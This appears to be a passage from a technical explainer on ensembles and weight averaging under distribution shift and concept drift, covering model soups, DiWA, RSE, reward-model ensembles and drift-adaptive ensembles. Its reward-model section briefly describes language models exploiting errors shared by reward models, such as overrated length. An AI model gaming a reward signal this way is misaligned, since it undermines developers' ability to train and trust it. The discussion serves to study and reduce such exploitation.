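In several studies, averaging weights gave higher accuracy after a shift than averaging predictions. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified network with one layer that selects features and one that classifies. A feature that both members have learned counts twice in an average of predictions, but four times in an average of weights because it's doubled in each layer. This helps if the shared features are mostly reliable, but it should hurt if both members have learned the same shortcut.

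Unlike the calibrated ensembles, weight averaging requires all members to have the same architecture. Kumar and colleagues also point out that choosing how far to move from the pretrained weights towards the fine-tuned ones may require data from after the shift.

### Model soups and DiWA

Wortsman and colleagues' *Model soups* (2022) extends the idea to many fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, trained with different settings. A "greedy" soup considers the versions in order of validation accuracy and adds one only if the average doesn't get worse. DiWA, the method of Ramé and colleagues, is very similar, and they also provide a theory of when it should help. For squared error without label noise, and M members trained by equally distributed procedures:

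```
expected error  =  squared bias  +  variance / M  +  (1 − 1/M) × covariance  +  locality term
```

The first three terms are the same as for an ordinary ensemble, with the correlation between members written as a covariance. The locality term is the error from averaging weights instead of predictions, and it grows with the squared distance between the members.

Earlier methods averaged versions of a network saved during one training run, and these versions tend to be alike. DiWA averages networks from separate runs with different learning rates, data orders, image alterations and training lengths. This lowers the covariance but moves the members further apart, which can increase the locality term. Ramé and colleagues found that DiWA works if the runs start from the same weights and their settings don't differ too much. They report that it was the best method at the time on all the real-world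 datasets in DomainBed, a collection of image tests in which the style or source of the pictures changes.

They argue from the decomposition that weight averaging helps with covariate shift, which increases variance, but not with concept shift, which increases bias. Averaging indeed failed on coloured digits whose colour predicts the opposite label after the shift. But a covariate shift towards kinds of input that never occur in training can also increase bias, because their formula for bias includes a term for such inputs.

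The link between covariate shift and variance is also less certain for real networks. Ramé and colleagues derive it by treating a very wide network as a Gaussian process, whose variance rises as the test inputs become less similar to the training inputs. But Abe and colleagues had found that deep ensembles don't behave much like Gaussian processes. The experiments are better evidence for DiWA than this part of the theory is.

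An older explanation for why weight averaging works is that it finds flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the training loss. Ramé and colleagues object that a training method that seeks flat regions directly does worse than weight averaging after the data distribution shifts.

### Choosing weights for changed class proportions

An ensemble can also protect against one specific kind of shift through the weight it gives each member. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, do this for label shift. Their method, RSE, combines the probabilities of fixed, already trained models and uses the Brier score as its error. An engineer first sets a target τ that is somewhat higher than the ensemble's current error. RSE then looks for the weights with the lowest fragility κ, which is the smallest number such that, for all class proportions:

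```
error after the shift  ≤  τ  +  κ × (divergence between the new and old class proportions)
```

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose 10% of the first hospital's patients have pneumonia, and an ensemble has an average error of 0.60 on these patients and 0.05 on the others, so its overall error is 0.105. With a target of 0.20, the fragility is 0.245. If an outbreak raises the share of pneumonia patients to 30%, the divergence is 0.154 and the guaranteed limit on the error is 0.238. The actual error would be 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215.

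As the example shows, someone who knows the error for each class can calculate the exact error for any class proportions without the guarantee. Fragility is more useful for choosing weights, because an engineer can minimise it without knowing the new proportions. RSE alternates between finding the class proportions that are worst for the current weights, allowing for how far they diverge from the old proportions, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error for those proportions.

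Cetinkaya and colleagues tested RSE with eight open language models on two text datasets. SST-5 has film reviews with five grades of sentiment, and TREC has questions of six types. They gradually increased the share of the class that the models found hardest, until the test set contained nothing else. Here "lowest average error" means choosing the weights with the lowest training loss, and "worst class" means choosing them for the class with the highest loss:

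| | RSE | Lowest average error | Worst class | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, original proportions | 48.0% | 52.9% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| SST-5, hardest class only | 36.3% | 28.3% | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| TREC, original proportions | 77.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 76.6% |
| TREC, hardest class only | 72.0% | 67.1% | 69.9% | 60.8% |

RSE was the least accurate of the four on SST-5 when the data distribution had not changed, and overtook the others only once the shift was fairly large. A lower target would have reduced this loss of accuracy, but also the protection against shift. The most extreme test is somewhat artificial, because a classifier that always predicted the hardest class would score 100% on it. Averaged over all degrees of shift, RSE was more accurate than the best single model by 0.4 points on SST-5 and 2.8 points on TREC.

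If a hospital can find out the new class frequencies, it can correct its old probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as in the earlier example of label shift. The study doesn't compare RSE with this correction, so the case for RSE is strongest when the new frequencies are unknown.

The guarantee doesn't cover changes within a class, such as pneumonia patients being older than before. It can be extended from classes to other groups, but only if the groups' shares change while the data within each group stays the same. It bounds the Brier score, not the number of wrong decisions. It also relies on estimates of the error in each class, which may be poor for rare classes.

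RSE also did somewhat better than the alternatives on shifts that the guarantee doesn't cover. On online comments that mention different demographic groups, its worst-group accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 57.7% for the next-best way of choosing weights. On news headlines from later years, its lead in the worst year was only 0.2 points. In another test, models had to find a letter hidden in a long sequence of numbers, and the shift moved the letter from the end to the middle. RSE scored 86.7%, the best single model 79.3% and a majority vote 40.1%. But Cetinkaya and colleagues had replaced one of their usual eight models for this test because it was unusually good at the task, and an engineer would probably have used that model alone.

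### Reward models

Reward models are classifiers that help to train language models. Given a question and two answers, a reward model predicts which answer people would prefer. It does so by giving each answer a score:

```
probability that people prefer A to B  =  1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))
```

Engineers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This changes the distribution of answers, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training data. The shift is also worse than a random one, because training favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

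Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers, and a reward model scores them with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score is then overrated by 2.5 on average. Averaging the scores of five such reward models lowers this to 1.1 if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 2.2 if the correlation is 0.7. Averaging therefore does little to reduce overrating when the reward models make similar errors.

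Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models that differed in their pretraining seeds with ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Reward models with similar accuracy on held-out preferences gave very different scores to the answers that optimisation produced, another example of underspecification. Both kinds of ensemble worked better than a single reward model, and those with different pretraining seeds worked best. In Yang and Park's later experiment with small transformers, the pretraining seed also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

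However, neither kind of ensemble stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all the reward models shared. For example, if the people who compared the answers tended to prefer longer ones, every reward model may learn to overrate length, whatever its seed.

*WARM* (2024), by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one, which matters because training a language model requires a very large number of scores. On a summarisation task, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

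Weight averaging only works on models that share their pretrained weights. This means WARM can't combine reward models with different pretraining seeds, which was the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. An engineer who can afford to run several reward models may get more protection from an ordinary ensemble of models pretrained with different seeds. Both studies used language models much smaller than those of 2026, and pretraining a large model several times just to vary the seed would be extremely expensive. Combining reward models built on different companies' open models would be a cheaper way to get variety, though they may still share errors that come from the preference data.

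## What if the distribution keeps changing?

So far, the hospital has trained its classifier once and then used it after a single shift. But patients, treatments and record-keeping can also keep changing from month to month, which engineers call drift. The hospital can update its classifier as new patients are diagnosed, but it must decide how quickly to phase out older records. Training only on the latest few patients gives the classifier high variance, while training on many years of records biases it towards the past.

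### How much old data to keep

Suppose the hospital only wants to know what share of its patients currently has pneumonia, and estimates it by averaging the labels (1 or 0) of the last w patients. If a single label has variance s, the average has variance s/w. Suppose also that the true share rises by d with each new patient. The patients in the window are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current share by dw/2:

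```
expected squared error  ≈  s / w     +  d² w² / 4
                        =  variance  +  squared bias
```

A longer window lowers the variance and raises the bias. The error is lowest where its derivative, −s/w² + d²w/2, equals zero:

```
best w  =  cube root of ( 2s / d² )
```

The variance of a label is highest, at 0.25, when half the patients have the disease. With s = 0.25:

| Window | Variance | Squared bias, d = 0.001 | Squared bias, d = 0.01 |
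|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0500 | under 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 17 | 0.0147 | 0.0001 | 0.0072 |
| 79 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.1560 |

The best window is about 79 patients at d = 0.001 and 17 at d = 0.01. When drift is ten times as fast, the best window is 4.6 times shorter and the lowest possible error is 4.6 times higher (0.022 instead of 0.0047).

No window brings the error to zero, because collecting more data takes time and the older data become outdated. Similarly, *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts* finds that a learner can track a rule that changes at random, but with a constant error that depends on the size of the drift.

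The best window also depends on whether the drift keeps the same direction. If the share moves up or down by d at random, many of the steps cancel, and the squared lag averages only about d²w/3. The best window is then √(3s)/d, which is 87 patients at d = 0.01, compared with 17 for steady drift.

Labels may also arrive late, as they did for Hand's bank, which needed two years to find out who had repaid. If the newest label is L steps old, the lag grows to d(L + w/2). With L = 100 and d = 0.001, the best window shrinks from 79 to about 45, and the lowest error rises from 0.0047 to 0.021. About half of this error comes from the delay alone, so changing the window can't remove that part.

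After a sudden change, it may be better to discard the old data. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) explains that the bias right after a change is essentially the gap between the new concept and the model's estimate of the old one, and that resetting the model can reduce it. For example, suppose the share of pneumonia patients jumps from 10% to 30%, and the hospital estimates it from a window of the latest 200 patients. Twenty patients after the jump, the window's expected squared error is 0.033, while an average of only the new patients has an error of 0.011. After just two patients, however, the window's error is 0.040 and the new-patient average's is 0.105. Resetting becomes the better choice after about six patients, if the hospital knows when the jump happened. The paper argues for methods that track changes continuously and don't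 need to detect them.

### Drift and flexibility

A real classifier must estimate many numbers from its window, and a more flexible one must estimate more. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) therefore expected the best classifier to depend on the speed of drift, in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*. Faster drift should call for faster forgetting, as in the formula. Faster forgetting leaves fewer examples, so it should favour a classifier with low variance. When drift is slow, the classifier can keep more data, so the variance that comes with low bias should do less harm. Zaidi and colleagues call the line of best combinations of drift rate, forgetting rate and bias/variance profile the "sweet path".

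They tested it with naive Bayes and two more flexible relatives, A1DE and A2DE. Besides single attribute values, A1DE counts pairs and A2DE counts triples, so they can represent more complicated relations but have much more to estimate. The 200 attributes in the experiment form 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million triples.

Half of the 200 attributes were noise. The others depended on the class and on one or two "parent" attributes. After every ten examples, the probabilities behind a random half of the attributes moved up or down by 0.05 for fast drift, 0.01 for medium drift or 0.0005 for slow drift. The class and the two parent attributes never drifted. Each classifier predicted the label of each of 5,000 examples before learning from it.

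Zaidi and colleagues tried windows of 20, 50 and 500 examples. They also tried exponential decay, where an example that is k steps old counts e^(−Dk) times as much as a new one. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, their decay rates of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.005 keep the equivalent of about 13, 40 and 400 examples. The table gives the error rates for the best window and the best decay rate:

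| Drift | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, window | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Fast, decay | 18.6% | 28.3% | 40.8% |
| Medium, window | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Medium, decay | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Slow, window | 2.89% | 1.56% | 1.51% |
| Slow, decay | 2.90% | 1.53% | 1.48% |

The simplest classifier (naive Bayes) was best under fast drift, the middle one (A1DE) under medium drift and the most flexible one (A2DE) under slow drift. Naive Bayes had a large advantage under fast drift, but A2DE beat A1DE under slow drift by only 0.05 percentage points. The study inferred bias and variance from the design of the classifiers rather than measuring them directly.

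The results on forgetting were less clear-cut. Under fast drift, naive Bayes did best with the shortest window, as expected, but A1DE and A2DE did better with longer ones. Zaidi and colleagues explain that these two could not learn the drifting relations with any window, because a short window held too few examples and a long one mixed different concepts. A long window did improve their estimates for the class and the parent attributes, which did not drift. Zaidi and colleagues suggest forgetting at different speeds for different attributes.

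These results give a reason to prefer simple classifiers even if Hand is wrong that fine structure disappears first. A flexible classifier may not have enough recent data to learn the structure, even if all of it drifts equally fast.

Zaidi and colleagues also compared their three classifiers with twelve established methods on four real data streams. The best version of their classifiers had a lower error than the best of the twelve on three streams: 32.7% against 33.4% on airline data, 10.6% against 13.0% on electricity data and 22.5% against 24.0% on sensor data. However, they chose the best window or decay rate after seeing the results and didn't tune the other methods in the same way. They had no practical way to choose these settings in advance or adjust them when the speed of drift changes.

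### Ensembles with members of different ages

On all four of these streams, the best of the twelve established methods was an ensemble. If the errors come from outdated data, averaging alone can't explain this. Members trained on the same earlier patients are all biased towards the past, and averaging their predictions leaves that bias unchanged. *DeepBooTS* (2025) makes the same point about averaging in forecasting under drift.

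Ensembles for drifting data therefore change their members over time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual cycle: train a new classifier on current data and add it, weight all members by their performance on current data, and remove those with the lowest weights. According to the review, this approach is accurate under gradual drift but requires a lot of computation and memory.

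*Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) describes a well-known example, an ensemble whose members keep learning from new examples and vote with different weights. At regular intervals, the method lowers the weight of members that make a mistake, removes members with very little weight, and adds a new member if the whole ensemble is wrong. In the software library scikit-multiflow, the default interval is 50 examples, each reduction halves the weight, and members are removed when their weight falls below 0.01. Seven mistakes at successive updates reduce a member's weight to 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, relative to a member that made none. An outdated member may therefore keep voting for about 350 examples, with decreasing influence.

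A new member has little bias towards the past but high variance, because it has learned from few examples, while an old member has low variance but more bias towards the past. The ensemble can move between a short memory and a long one by changing its members' weights, so nobody has to choose a single window in advance.

Kolter and Maloof found that their method did better on thirty datasets than unweighted ensembles of fixed size and than single learners that only update themselves. The first version, described in *Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2003), had learned two artificial drifting concepts almost as well as its base learners learned each concept separately. *Using additive expert ensembles to cope with concept drift* (Kolter and Maloof, 2005) proves limits on how many mistakes a related ensemble method makes on any stretch of the data, relative to the mistakes of a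 single learner on that stretch alone.

The weights' contribution is less clear. *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning* (Minku, White and Yao, 2010) reports that Street and Kim, who published an early ensemble method for data streams in 2001, found no consistent improvement from weighting the members.

Removing old members can also be a mistake if old conditions return, as they might at the hospital every winter. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes methods that store outdated models and reactivate them when an earlier concept comes back.

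### Diversity before and after a change

Minku and colleagues studied whether diversity by itself helps an ensemble cope with drift. They used online bagging, in which each member trains on every new example a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Setting λ = 1 approximates ordinary bagging, and lowering λ makes the members more diverse because they share fewer training examples.

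The experiments used ensembles of 25 decision trees, trained on six artificial problems. In one problem, a point's class depended on whether it was inside a circle, and the circle's radius increased partway through the data. Each problem had nine versions, one for each combination of three sizes and three speeds of change.

Before the change, the least diverse ensembles usually had the lowest error. Afterwards, more diverse ensembles did as well or better. The table gives the number of problems, out of six, in which the best of the more diverse ensembles differed significantly from the one with λ = 1. Times are fractions of the number of training examples before the change (500 or 1,000).

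| Time since the change began | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Diversity made the initial rise in error smaller, but the error of less diverse ensembles fell faster and usually ended up as low or lower. The best amount of diversity depended very little on how fast the distribution changed.

The benefit may not come from diversity itself, because λ also determines how much each member learns. λ = 0.005 worked best shortly after the largest and fastest change to the circle. At that setting, each member trains on only about 5 of the 1,000 examples from before the change. It has hardly learned the old concept, so it has less to unlearn. It is equally slow to learn the new one. This would explain both the smaller initial rise in error and the slow recovery.

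Minku and colleagues suggested keeping several ensembles with different levels of diversity and starting a new one after detecting a change. Minku and Yao developed this into a method in *DDD* and reported better accuracy than other approaches.

### Recent evidence from credit data

An ensemble can also adapt without retraining by changing its members' weights for each new case. *A Novel Dynamic Ensemble Learning (DEL) Framework to Combat The Dataset Shift* (Zhang, Andreeva and Dong, 2025) tests this on 3,058 defaulted debts of 715 US companies from 1987 to 2020. The ensemble predicts a number rather than a class, namely loss given default, the share of a debt that a lender loses when the borrower defaults.

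In their most successful method, each member uses a random subset of the inputs. A member gets no weight for a new case if one of its inputs is outside the range of the training data. For example, if interest rates are lower than ever before, only members that ignore interest rates contribute to the prediction. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over five tests in which the test data always came later than the training data:

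| Type of member | Single model | Bagging | Random inputs, equal weights | Random inputs, adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.191 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| Neural network | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.139 | 0.131 |
| Random forest | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.114 |
| Boosted trees | 0.122 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.112 |

Adapting the weights lowered the error for every type of member. But for linear regression and nearest neighbours, most of the improvement came from giving the members different inputs, which requires no adaptation.

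Some ensembles did worse than a single model. Bagging increased the error of neural networks, possibly because each network had less data to learn from. Another method divided the training data into clusters, trained one member on each, and gave more weight to members whose cluster was close to the new case. This method increased the error for linear regression, neural networks and random forests, probably because the clusters changed over time. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly cite the study as showing that ensembling helped all the models, which is true of the best ensemble for each model but not of every ensemble.

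Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to covariate shift, because the distribution of every input changed significantly between 1987–2009 and 2010–2020, while the distribution of losses hardly changed. But if important inputs change a lot and their relation to the losses stays the same, the losses should usually change too. Stable losses could therefore also mean that the relation changed, which ignoring out-of-range inputs wouldn't correct. The study also doesn't compare its ensembles with a model that the lender regularly retrains.

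*Incremental Hybrid Ensemble with Graph Attention and Frequency-Domain Features* (Wang, 2025) describes an ensemble for predicting loan defaults that updates every week on new data and adjusts its members' weights according to their performance. Wang reports that this improves long-term stability. But outcomes arrive late, so even weekly updates may rely on loans made years earlier.
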